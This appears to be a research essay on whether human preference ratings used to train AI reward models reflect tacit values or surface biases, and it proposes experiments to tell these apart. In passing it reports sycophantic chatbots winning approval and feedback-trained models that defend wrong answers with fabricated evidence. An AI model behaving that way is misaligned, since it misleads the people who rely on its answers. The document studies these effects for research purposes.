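r + θₖδ,

where r is the answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer has some feature (being long, say) and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the rater's bias towards that feature. Now add a constant c to the quality of every answer that has the feature, and subtract c from every rater's bias:

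(r + cδ) + (θₖ − c)δ = r + θₖδ.

The perceived scores and the predicted chance of every choice are the same as before. In MultiPref, being longer was worth about 0.99 points, which could be all bias, all quality, or any mixture of the two.

If enough raters judged the same pairs, their votes can show how they differ from one another, for example that one favours long answers by half a point more than another. But a tacit value that everyone shares would look identical in the votes to a surface cue that sways everyone. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between these two readings a normative decision. They suggest that a few judgments by people known to be unbiased could help establish the shared level, though someone would first have to decide who is unbiased.

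### Confidence and agreement

Raters' response to confidence depends on the setting. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from paid raters, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often, according to Movva and colleagues. On Reddit, definite and unqualified answers won 8 points more often. In PRISM, whose participants often discussed contested subjects, asserting a definite opinion counted against an answer. People may be judging whether the confidence suits the question, which they could reasonably care about.

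People comparing answers may also take confidence or detail as a sign of knowledge they cannot check. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence. People approved of the answers more, though correctness barely changed. These people presumably did value evidence, but they responded to something that only looked like it.

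Agreement with the user can work in a similar way. Earlier research cited in the same review found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

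More flattery does not always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree with the user. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and 198 others each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. But they rated the two versions told to be agreeable no higher than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users a great deal.

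In a separate test where simulated users argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. The participants in the discussions did not see those mistakes, so they were not knowingly choosing respect over truth. They may have disliked the manner of the disagreement.

Most people would say they value feeling understood. A chatbot that agrees with everything can give raters that feeling without understanding them, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward agreement in place of understanding. Calling agreement a surface cue is therefore only partly right, because the rater has a value in mind and the cue misleads them about whether the answer meets it.

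### Voting against a refusal

Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found there. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

These votes could express a value, since a voter may believe that adults are entitled to what they ask for, or may resent being lectured by a machine. But autonomy and respect are values people can already name, and developers warn against needless refusals in their documents. On this reading, the voters were weighing one stated norm against another, and no tacit value was involved.

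A voter who marks down a refusal may simply have wanted the content. On LMArena, voters usually typed the request themselves, and anyone the answer might harm has no vote. The raters of HH-RLHF were paid to assess replies, and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost there by 14 points. A person who asks for something and a person paid to assess the reply may judge the same refusal differently, even if they hold the same values.

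The result also counts against a simple form of the norm-breach account. If raters mainly punished breaches of stated norms, the unsafe answer should have lost. A defender could plausibly reply that a refusal breaks the most obvious norm, which is to do what the user asked. But this reply weakens the account, because if some stated norm can explain almost any choice, the account predicts little.

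Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which this feature was strongest. On a standard test where guessing would give 25%, a reward model trained on the altered data picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, up from 8.9%. Its other abilities did not get worse. Developers may be right to reverse votes for dangerous content, but doing so lets a stated norm override people's choices and does not explain why they made them.

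Guessing the value behind a vote is risky even when the subject seems obvious. Raters in Community Alignment marked down answers that stressed sustainability, probably because it was irrelevant and not because they were indifferent to the environment. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference also seems less likely because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

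### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness also raise doubts about whether people know what they chose. In the original experiment, published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had not picked and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time.

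*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, side by side, and picked the better one. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer, and the person was asked to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

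Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. Nine of these 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people had noticed it without objecting. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

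Wu had AI raters trace the content of each justification, and checked their work by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Neither (too vague to trace) | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu interprets the experiment as challenging the assumption that raters have stable preferences they can report. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on their reports, since at least 42 times someone explained a choice by citing features of the answer they had rejected.

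It is much weaker evidence against recognition. The swap came after the choice, when the alternative was no longer in view. To notice it, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, while the page presented the other one as their choice. They could still have recognized the better answer when they chose. Among the justifications that Wu could trace to one answer or the other, 62% matched the answer originally chosen. Those participants had remembered some of their reasons, or at least some of the text, without realizing that the answer had changed.

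Many of the choices may also have been close. The participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, and someone who barely preferred an answer has little to remember. Repeating the experiment with pairs about which people feel strongly would be more informative. If raters who had chosen the reply asking the dog's name then defended the one about hindsight, it would be harder to believe they had cared about the difference.

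The study also does not show that the labels used in training are wrong. Ordinary projects record the choice when the rater makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might easily miss the damage. When half were reversed at random, the labels carried no information, yet the model's scores still tended to rise with an answer's length (a rank correlation of 0.39). So if raters choose almost at random between close answers, a reward model may favour length even though the raters did not.

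### One answer at a time, or two together

How people give their judgments can also change the result. Bansal, Dang and Grover had people score answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and had people pick the better of two answers. For 500 pairs, the scores and the comparisons matched only 41% of the time.

The two methods favoured opposite answers in only 14% of the pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other favoured an answer. Some of the conflict is also ordinary disagreement between people. One person's comparisons agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two was a tie.

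Still, how people were asked to judge seems to have mattered. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the answers separately penalized the dense one for not following the instructions. The method also affected how models were evaluated. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model's selections had a win rate of 45.1% and the score-trained model's 39.2%. When the judges scored answers separately, the two did about equally well.

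The psychologist Christopher Hsee described a likely reason in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered $24 and those shown the torn one offered $20. People can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number of entries affects their offers only when they see both dictionaries.

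If Hsee is right, people comparing answers give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in a single answer. These could include attention to a particular person, but also length, since a 300-word answer seems neither long nor short until it appears next to a 150-word one. Comparisons may therefore lead people to weigh surface cues more heavily, as well as tacit values.

A user normally reads only one answer, though. The woman whose dog died would not see the other reply, so a difference that people notice only when comparing the two might not affect her. Or one reply might comfort her and the other might not, without her knowing why. To find out, researchers would have to give each reply to different people and ask how they felt afterwards.

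Forced choices can also produce unstable verdicts, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows with AI judges. One model's scores for paired answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, yet it still picked winners, and its pick often changed when it judged the same pair again. Human raters who must choose may be just as inconsistent when they have no real preference.

### Whether giving reasons makes choices worse

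Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that people who analysed their reasons made judgments that agreed less with expert opinion. In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who had first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who had simply tasted. In the second, 243 students chose among college courses. Both analysing reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course led to choices further from expert opinion. If the unstated part of a judgment were mostly noise or bias, thinking about reasons should have improved the students' choices.

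Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons settle on ones that come easily to mind and are easy to put into words, and then judge by those. The students' unexamined reactions to jam must have contained some information about quality, because analysis made their ratings less accurate. The unstated part of their judgment was therefore worth having, unlike the effect of a stocking's position in a row.

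The experts, however, were trained tasters who had rated the jams on 16 named qualities, including sweetness and aroma. People with better training and vocabulary could state what the students could not. This fits the weaker claim that people cannot state some standards unaided, but does not support the claim that nobody could state them.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the task. In a 2000 experiment by McMackin and Slovic, giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. A large replication in 2015 failed to support Dijksterhuis's better-known claim that people make complex choices better after distraction than after conscious thought.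 That result does not refute the jam study, but it is a reason for caution about small experiments in this area, including the jam study, which had 49 students.

Raters who must explain their choices between AI answers will probably be better at judging answers to arithmetic problems and worse at judging answers meant to console someone. A developer could ask for reasons after a random half of the choices, without telling raters in advance which half. Each request would then come too late to affect the choice it concerns, though raters might soon begin to choose with an explanation in mind.

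### When an unstated response counts as a value

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The signs they propose include stability over time and consistency across wordings. Both also help identify tacit values, but a bias can be stable and consistent too. There is good reason to call an unstated response a value if it is stable over time and across changes in presentation, and if people with the relevant experience share it and endorse it on reflection.

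Stability is the easiest to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A repeat judgment of "about the same" counted as a change, so 59% is further above chance than it would be if people had only two options. Still, the sample is tiny, and about a quarter of the strong preferences changed.

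Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in PRISM where a person had scored the same reply more than once. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, presumably because people don't have much of a view about a greeting. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and a person who values both fairness and frankness might see it differently from one day to the next. An unstable judgment can therefore come from a conflict between two real values. Someone may also score replies consistently only because they like long answers.

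To rule out that sort of liking, researchers can change features that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the use of bold type, and see whether the preference persists. To test for the effect of length, *JudgmentBench* describes regenerating the weaker answer so that whichever answer was longer is now shorter, then having people judge the pair again. Rewording can also change people's judgments. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that a person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

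This test requires deciding first which features are only presentation. Putting the plainer reply about the dog into bullet points would lose no information, but it would make the reply grotesque. The reply's wording and rhythm may be much of what people respond to. A researcher who treated tone as a surface cue would remove the value along with the bias.

Relevant experience is required because many raters have little basis for judging what they read. For the replies about the dog, suitable raters would be people who have lost an animal, and perhaps vets, who often have to break such news. If they agreed with one another more than other raters did, even after the researchers had matched the answers for length and layout, that would suggest experience had taught them to recognize something in the answers. But experienced people can also agree because they share a habit, as teachers might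 if they had all learned to reward long essays. Or they can all understand a word differently from the developer, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

A value can be real even if nobody else shares it. The 18% of raters who prefer paragraphs are not mistaken, and one person may care about something that nobody else notices. A developer could learn such a value from that person's choices and apply it only for them. Agreement matters when some people's choices will shape a model that everyone uses.

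Endorsement separates a value from a bias, and it is the hardest criterion to establish. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when looking back on it later. This definition accounts for regret, as when someone who enjoyed a flattering chatbot wishes a month later that it had been frank. But months of flattery could also change what the person wants, in which case the chatbot would have partly caused their later approval.

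People usually endorse a standard by considering a statement of it, but a tacit value has no adequate statement, so it is hard for people to endorse one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using a language model to help users turn latent values into stated preferences through dialogue. If users can state a value with this help, comparisons were not needed to convey it. When the dialogue fails, they may endorse a more respectable substitute. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, though urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

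A developer could instead ask people to endorse examples, by training a reward model on a rater's choices, using it to select new replies, and asking the rater whether these are the kind they had in mind. Reilly and Doherty's subjects did something similar when they recognized their own policies among other people's. But approving examples also relies on recognition, so the cue that influenced the original choices could influence the approval too. Wu's participants readily approved of answers they had rejected moments before.

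A more promising approach is to ask raters about alternative explanations for their choices. They may not be able to say what they responded to, but they can say whether a particular influence should have counted. Most people who learned that they had chosen an answer for its length would probably want to reconsider. Someone who had liked a chatbot's support in a quarrel might feel differently on learning that it had also told the other person they were right. If raters reject each such influence, and their preference persists when researchers remove it, they have endorsed what is left without having to describe it. The procedure can exclude only influences that somebody has thought of, so a bias nobody has named would be mistaken for a value.

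## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

To test whether raters respond to a tacit value, researchers need pairs of answers in which one reflects the value better than the other. They also need a way to identify the better answer without the usual written criterion, because if they could write one, the value would not be tacit.

### Finding the better answer without a description

One way to tell the two accounts apart is to rely on people with experience. Sorting day-old chicks by sex is the usual example of a skill that experts cannot explain. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that expert sorters often claim to have no idea how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, say that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each chick for less than half a second.

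Anyone can check a sorter's verdict by waiting for the chick to grow up. Replies to a grieving person can't be checked that way, so researchers would have to rely on agreement among experienced people. They could ask people who have lost an animal to choose between pairs of replies, and keep the pairs on which most of them agree. They would then show those pairs to a new group of people who have lost an animal and to a group who haven't. The experienced group has to be new because some of the first group's agreement will be luck.

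If only the experienced people agree, they have learned something, but they may have learned it from words. Researchers could check by giving the inexperienced group whatever written advice exists. In chick sexing, advice helps more than the experts' remarks would suggest. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a blog post from Last Word on Nothing, reports that novices in the 1987 study improved significantly after detailed instructions on what to look for.

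Another experiment would randomly give people who bring a chatbot a real question one of two replies, then ask them a month later whether they were glad of it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues did something similar when they asked students, after three weeks, how satisfied they were with a poster. Recipients wouldn't have to explain what was good about the reply. But one reply has little effect on a month of someone's life, so the study would need many people, and those who received flattery might still be pleased with it.

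Researchers can also invent a standard and teach it only through examples, as in experiments on artificial grammars. Participants might learn how an imaginary user, Mara, likes chatbots to answer her. They see two replies, guess which she preferred, and find out whether they were right. The hidden rule could be that she prefers whichever reply addresses the last thing she mentioned. After enough practice, the participants judge new pairs without feedback and try to state the rule. Because the researchers know the rule, they can also check whether a reward model trained on the participants' choices has learned it.

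However, no participant cares about Mara's rule, and its inventors wrote it down, so somebody could state it. Teaching a hidden rule can show whether comparisons can convey something that raters cannot put into words. To find out whether raters have values of that kind, researchers need evidence from experienced people or from later satisfaction, preferably both, because the two can mislead for different reasons.

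### Pairs that separate stated norms from a tacit value

Design 1 uses four replies to each request. Two follow every stated norm and two break one, and within each pair, one reply honours the tacit value and the other neglects it. Experienced people could write these versions without describing the value, by improving or spoiling a reply while keeping its information the same. The researchers match the replies for length and layout. Other experienced people then choose between them without knowing which version is which, and a separate group scores every reply against published guidelines.

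The most informative pairs contain two compliant replies, only one of which honours the value. The recognition account predicts that raters will favour that reply. The norm-breach account predicts that they will split evenly or follow any surface cue left unmatched. The researchers should decide in advance how close two replies' compliance scores must be to count as equal, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Including pairs in which one reply breaks a norm and the other neglects the value would also show how raters weigh compliance against the value.

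Published studies already use most of the necessary precautions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people compare reports in random order, under neutral labels and with nothing to identify the model. *DramaGrow* (2026), a test of AI judges on serial drama, included 30 pairs with deliberate alterations and did not tell raters which pairs these were. In 27 of the 30, a majority of raters confirmed that the alteration was valid. Design 1 needs the same check, because if experienced people cannot tell the spoiled reply from the original, we can learn nothing from an even split among ordinary raters.

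*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) comes close to separating compliance from preference. Annotators compared 30 matched pairs of texts and answered two separate questions about each pair: which text followed the constraints better, and which was better written overall. But the same person answered both questions about a pair, so their judgment of the constraints could have influenced their judgment of the writing. Researchers could avoid this by asking different people each question.

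Raters must also give their judgments in the same format throughout. Bansal and colleagues found that separate scores and direct comparisons conflicted mostly when people saw the two answers as close in quality. Pairs that differ only in a tacit value will often be close.

No published study appears to have crossed stated norms with a tacit value in this way, although the experiment would not be very large.

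### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose raters pick the reply that honours the tacit value 62% of the time. That is how often a rater would pick it in the two-attribute model if the value had a weight of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of telling 62% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need

n = [(1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.62 × 0.38)) / (0.62 − 0.50)]² ≈ 134

judgments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between errors in the two directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two square roots measure how much a single choice varies if the true figure is 50% or 62%.

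So the experiment needs about 130 judgments if all of them are independent, which they will not be if people judge several pairs and several people judge each pair. The five raters in *DramaGrow* all judged the same 135 pairs. The researchers treated the resulting 675 records as correlated observations of 135 pairs, not as 675 independent samples. A rough correction multiplies the number of judgments by

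1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + (k − 1)ρ₂,

where m is the number of people who judge each pair and k is the number of pairs each person judges. The correlation between two people's judgments of the same pair is ρ₁, and the correlation between one person's judgments of two pairs is ρ₂. If m and k are both 10, and the correlations are 0.1 and 0.05, the multiplier is 2.35 and the experiment needs about 315 judgments. Thirty-two people judging ten pairs each, spread over 32 pairs, would provide 320.

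Adding raters cannot make up for having too few pairs. If ρ₁ is 0.1, 13 pairs are not enough however many people judge them, because every rater sees the same chance differences in wording.

Judging 320 comparisons would take about ten hours at 1.92 minutes each, the median time in *JudgmentBench*. Preparing the replies and finding experienced people to judge them would take more effort.

A single rater can also shift the result of a small panel, as *ProactBench* (2026) shows. Its eight raters expressed a preference in 144 comparisons and favoured one kind of reply in 79.9% of them. One rater had worked faster than a limit the researchers had set beforehand. Without that person's 20 comparisons, the figure rose to 89.5%, so this rater must have picked the generally preferred reply only about 4 times in 20. If the expected preference is only 62%, one or two such raters could hide it.

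### Changing the guidelines

In Design 2, researchers show the same pairs of replies to three groups of raters, assigned at random. The first group reads no guidelines. The second reads guidelines that cover the norms some of the replies break, such as a warning against false reassurance. The third reads equally long and strict guidelines about something that never differs between the replies, such as how to cite sources.

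Some raters read guidelines on citation because reading any rulebook may make people look for violations. Suppose raters without guidelines choose the more tactful of two compliant replies 62% of the time, and those who read the citation guidelines choose it 50% of the time. This would suggest that rules distract people from unwritten values even when the rules are irrelevant to the case. Detecting that drop takes about 270 independent judgments in each group, roughly four times the total needed to compare one group with an even split.

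If the recognition account is right, raters in all three groups should prefer the more tactful reply, though perhaps less strongly after reading guidelines. If the norm-breach account is right, guidelines should matter mostly when a reply breaks one, and every group should split about evenly when both replies comply.

If the relevant guidelines don't change raters' choices, the raters may have already known those norms, or they may not have read the document. Adding an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on ending a reply with a question, would help separate these possibilities. That rule would count against the reply that asks the dead dog's name. Raters who chose that reply anyway, but can repeat the rule afterwards, would have put something else ahead of a stated norm.

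The three groups in Röttger and colleagues' study of hate speech come closest to this design, but those people labelled single posts, and the researchers measured how far they agreed. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) describes a related comparison without random assignment. Researchers in language processing, using only written definitions of each type of edit, compared edits written by people with edits written by a model. The model's edits followed the definitions more strictly, and seeing the two side by side exposed small flaws in the human edits that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The paper still treats the human edits as valid. People who are given a definition therefore seem to notice minor breaches of it, but no other group judged the same edits without the definition.

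Ordinary projects can't provide the missing comparison, because they give every rater the same instructions and often require raters to follow them. The manual for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbots' advice, warns raters that work that doesn't follow the guidelines "will not be accepted". An experiment should pay raters the same whether or not they follow the guidelines. Otherwise, the result will mainly show what people do to get paid.

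### Removing a merit or adding a fault

The norm-breach account holds that raters notice faults more readily than missing merits. To test this with Design 3, researchers take a good reply and make two worse versions, one by removing a merit and the other by adding a fault. They show the versions to a separate group, point out each change, and ask how much worse it makes the reply. They keep only merits and faults that this group considers equally important. New raters then compare the original with one of the worse versions without being told what was changed.

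Suppose one altered version of an answer has an added fault and another has a missing merit. Suppose also that each change is worth one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that a rater who notices it picks the original 73% of the time. Raters who notice both changes should prefer the original equally often in both comparisons. If raters always notice the added fault but notice the missing merit only half the time, and otherwise guess, the original will win 73% of comparisons with the first version and 62% with the second.

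Removing a sentence shortens a reply and adding one lengthens it, so the researchers should replace a neutral sentence in both cases. They should also collect the judgments of importance from side-by-side comparisons, as in the main experiment. Each person in another group could see only one reply, which should increase omission neglect.

To find out whether stated norms also matter, researchers would need answers with faults that guidelines mention, such as false reassurance, and answers with faults that guidelines can hardly define, such as a glib turn of phrase. If raters penalize glibness as heavily as false reassurance, they are looking for faults, including ones the guidelines don't state.

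One study already gives some reason to doubt that people spot faults easily. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of short texts. People who could read an AI model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found about 50% more of the flaws that writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. One flawed summary, for example, omitted the fact that the story took place in a video game, but the study did not compare omissions with errors.

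### Passing a standard on in words

In Design 4, a rater chooses between many pairs of replies and then writes down the criteria behind the choices. Another person or an AI model uses those criteria to predict the rater's choices on new pairs. The researchers compare the accuracy of these predictions with how often the rater makes the same choice when a pair is repeated, which shows roughly how predictable the choices are. They also compare it with the accuracy of a person or model that has seen the rater's earlier choices but not the criteria.

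If raters mainly apply stated norms, the written criteria should predict their choices almost as well as the raters' own consistency allows. If raters respond to tacit values, predictions learned from examples of their choices should be more accurate than predictions based on the criteria. If neither method predicts the choices well, the raters may have been inconsistent, or there may have been too few examples to learn from.

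A poor interview can make any standard look like one people cannot put into words. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two conditions for claiming that people have learned something without being aware of it. The Information Criterion requires researchers to test awareness of the information that people actually used. The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test that can detect everything relevant that people consciously know, or at least detect it as well as the task in which they showed what they had learned.

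They illustrate both with a 1987 experiment in which a target moved between four quarters of a screen. Its position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on four of the previous six. People got faster at finding it but could not state the rule, and the experimenters counted a report as correct only if it gave a complete sequence. But the sixth trial alone helped predict the seventh. If the target had appeared in one particular quarter on the sixth, it was twice as likely to go to either of two quarters as to either of the others. Someone who had noticed only this could have responded faster, but the experimenters would have given them no credit for reporting it. People also answered the questions without the screen and keys that might have helped them remember.

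The question "What principle did you follow?" would fail the Information Criterion for a rater who disliked the phrase "the depth of your grief", because that rater was reacting to a phrase rather than following a principle. Asking raters to answer from memory at the end of a session would probably fail the Sensitivity Criterion. A better interviewer would show the rater the pairs again and ask for hunches and particular words as well as rules. Each *DramaGrow* rater quoted a passage as evidence for every preference, which is a good start.

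Shanks and St. John were writing about awareness, and someone can be aware of a quality without being able to describe it. They accept that people often perform better than they can explain, and deny only that this proves unconscious learning. A developer who needs written criteria has a problem if raters cannot explain their standard, whether or not they are aware of it. But the developer still needs to know whether a better question would have led raters to explain it.

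No interview can settle whether a value is tacit. *Implicit learning 50 years on* points out that proving knowledge is implicit requires proving a complete absence of awareness, which it calls "an essentially intractable problem". *Implicit learning* (2023), a review chapter, lists forgetting and unreliable measures among other difficulties. A relay can show that a particular interviewer and reader failed to transmit a standard. The case for a tacit value becomes stronger if better interviewers and readers fail too.

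### What happened in relays so far

In the late 1980s, Robert Mathews and colleagues had people learn an artificial grammar and instruct others in it. On each trial, participants picked the one valid string of letters out of five and were told whether they were right. They did 200 trials a week for three weeks, and after every ten trials they recorded instructions for a partner, who attempted the same task without feedback. In *THIYOS*, Druhan and Mathews (1989) chose two of these participants at random and examined what their partners had missed. The partners did much better than chance but never as well as the people instructing them.

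Druhan and Mathews turned the two participants' instructions into 104 and 144 rules, such as choosing strings that begin with SCT, and wrote a program to apply them. The program performed about as well as the human partners. Druhan and Mathews then let the program adjust the weight of each rule, using feedback on its answers. After three passes through the trials, it performed almost as well as the original participants. So the participants seem to have stated the rules quite adequately but left out how much weight each should have when they conflict.

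If raters are similar, a developer could close much of the articulation gap by fitting the weights of a written rubric to people's choices. A relay between raters should therefore include a version that uses the rater's own criteria with fitted weights. However, the program was trained repeatedly on the same trials used to measure it, and it had more than a hundred adjustable rules, so it may have partly learned the answers. Shanks and St. John also object that people giving instructions from memory are unlikely to convey everything they know.

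In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, two lay raters learned a standard much closer to the case of the dead dog. They scored 191 chatbot answers on three scales, using a rubric the study's two authors had written. Their average scores agreed with the authors' at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that people can pass on a standard for advice, including where empathy goes wrong. But the raters also had worked examples, so they did not learn the standard from words alone. And because the authors wrote the standard down at the start, the result does not show whether they left out anything people care about.

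A written description of a rater's personality seems to convey much less about which replies the rater will prefer than a written standard does. In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) had 241 people and 200 AI agents place ideas on a line between two opposites, such as a beach between "calm" and "crowded". Each agent had a written profile, and both people and agents completed questionnaires about their personality and how they make decisions. People's placements were closer to those of the agent with the most similar traits than to those of a random agent, but the effect was small (0.27 standard deviations).

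Spangher and colleagues ran the largest study comparing written criteria with learning from choices. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, from votes on jokes and stories to prizes for academic papers. AI systems read the texts and outcomes, proposed criteria that might explain the outcomes, and scored each text on those criteria. The researchers then compared how well these scores and a model trained directly on the texts predicted people's judgments. Written criteria captured at least 85% of what was predictable in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in the fields where they did worst, including fiction and peer review.

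This search for criteria is much more thorough than asking raters for them. The researchers also estimated how much predictions would improve if they found the remaining criteria. They multiplied the improvement from the last round by μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new, and added an allowance for rare but valuable criteria. For example, if the last round had improved predictions by one point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the estimate would be a quarter of a point before the allowance.

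The gap also grew with the number of people contributing to a judgment, as one would expect from Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out several other explanations, not to have measured tacit knowledge. The judgments they studied also come from real votes and decisions about creative and professional work, not from comparisons of a chatbot's replies, so the size of the gap in judgments of consolation or tact is still unknown.

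*JudgmentBench* tested whether people could better distinguish texts of different quality by comparing them or by scoring them against rubrics. People did better with comparisons, even though scoring a text with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes and a comparison took less than half as long. This favours comparisons for eliciting people's judgments. But the researchers had prepared the texts at different levels of quality, so they needed an independent criterion to decide beforehand which were excellent and which merely good.

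### Telling answers apart and explaining the difference

Saunders and colleagues developed a measure that would work well as a template for raters. They wanted to know whether an AI model can explain the flaws it detects in its own answers, and measured three levels of performance:

- G (generator): the quality of a typical answer from the model.
- D (discriminator): the quality when the model writes two answers and selects the one it considers less flawed.
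- C (critique): the quality when the model criticizes both answers, and the choice depends on how severe a human finds the valid criticisms.

The difference between D and C shows how much better the model is at detecting flaws than at explaining them. One measure of quality is how often the selected answer beats one of the two picked at random. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect judge scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer and counts as a tie.

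The models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition problems and a reading test. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. The models date from 2022, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

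Researchers could do the same with people. For each of many pairs of replies, a rater picks the reply they think is better and writes a criticism of each. A second person then picks a reply after reading only the criticisms, because seeing the replies might let them recognize the better one for themselves. If experienced judges find that the rater picked the better reply clearly more often than the second person did, the rater could recognize the better replies without being able to explain what made them better.

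Such a gap can still come from a surface cue. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model might recognize certain people's writing style and guess that their summaries usually contain flaws, without having found any. Their measurement of C could also hide a gap. A human threw out the invalid criticisms, so the model could make criticisms it was unsure about and get credit for those that happened to be valid. It did not have this advantage when choosing directly.

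Later studies of AI critics suggest refinements. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that models may continue to struggle with self-criticism, since a model aware of a flaw would presumably not have produced it. In *CriticEval* (2024), models were better at correcting an answer or giving feedback on it than at comparing two answers, because a comparison requires an accurate analysis of both. If people are similar, raters may be better at explaining a single reply than a choice between two, so a relay should let them do either.

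*RealCritic* (2025) argues for judging a criticism by its effectiveness, whereas some earlier tests checked only whether its verdict was right. Applying this to raters would mean giving their criticism to a writer and seeing whether the writer can use it to improve the reply. "Be warmer" would probably fail this test as a criticism of the reply about hindsight.

### Choosing with and without reasons

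In Design 5, researchers randomly assign raters to one of three groups. The first group only chooses between two replies. The second knows from the start that it must justify every choice. The third, a control group, writes something else of the same length, such as a summary of the two replies, so that it spends as much time on the text as the second.

If raters respond to tacit values, having to give reasons should weaken their preference between two replies that both follow the norms, much as analysing reasons made students' jam ratings agree less with experts' in Wilson and Schooler's study. It should hardly change raters' reactions to clear breaches of the norms. If raters already choose by stated norms, giving reasons should make little difference in either case.

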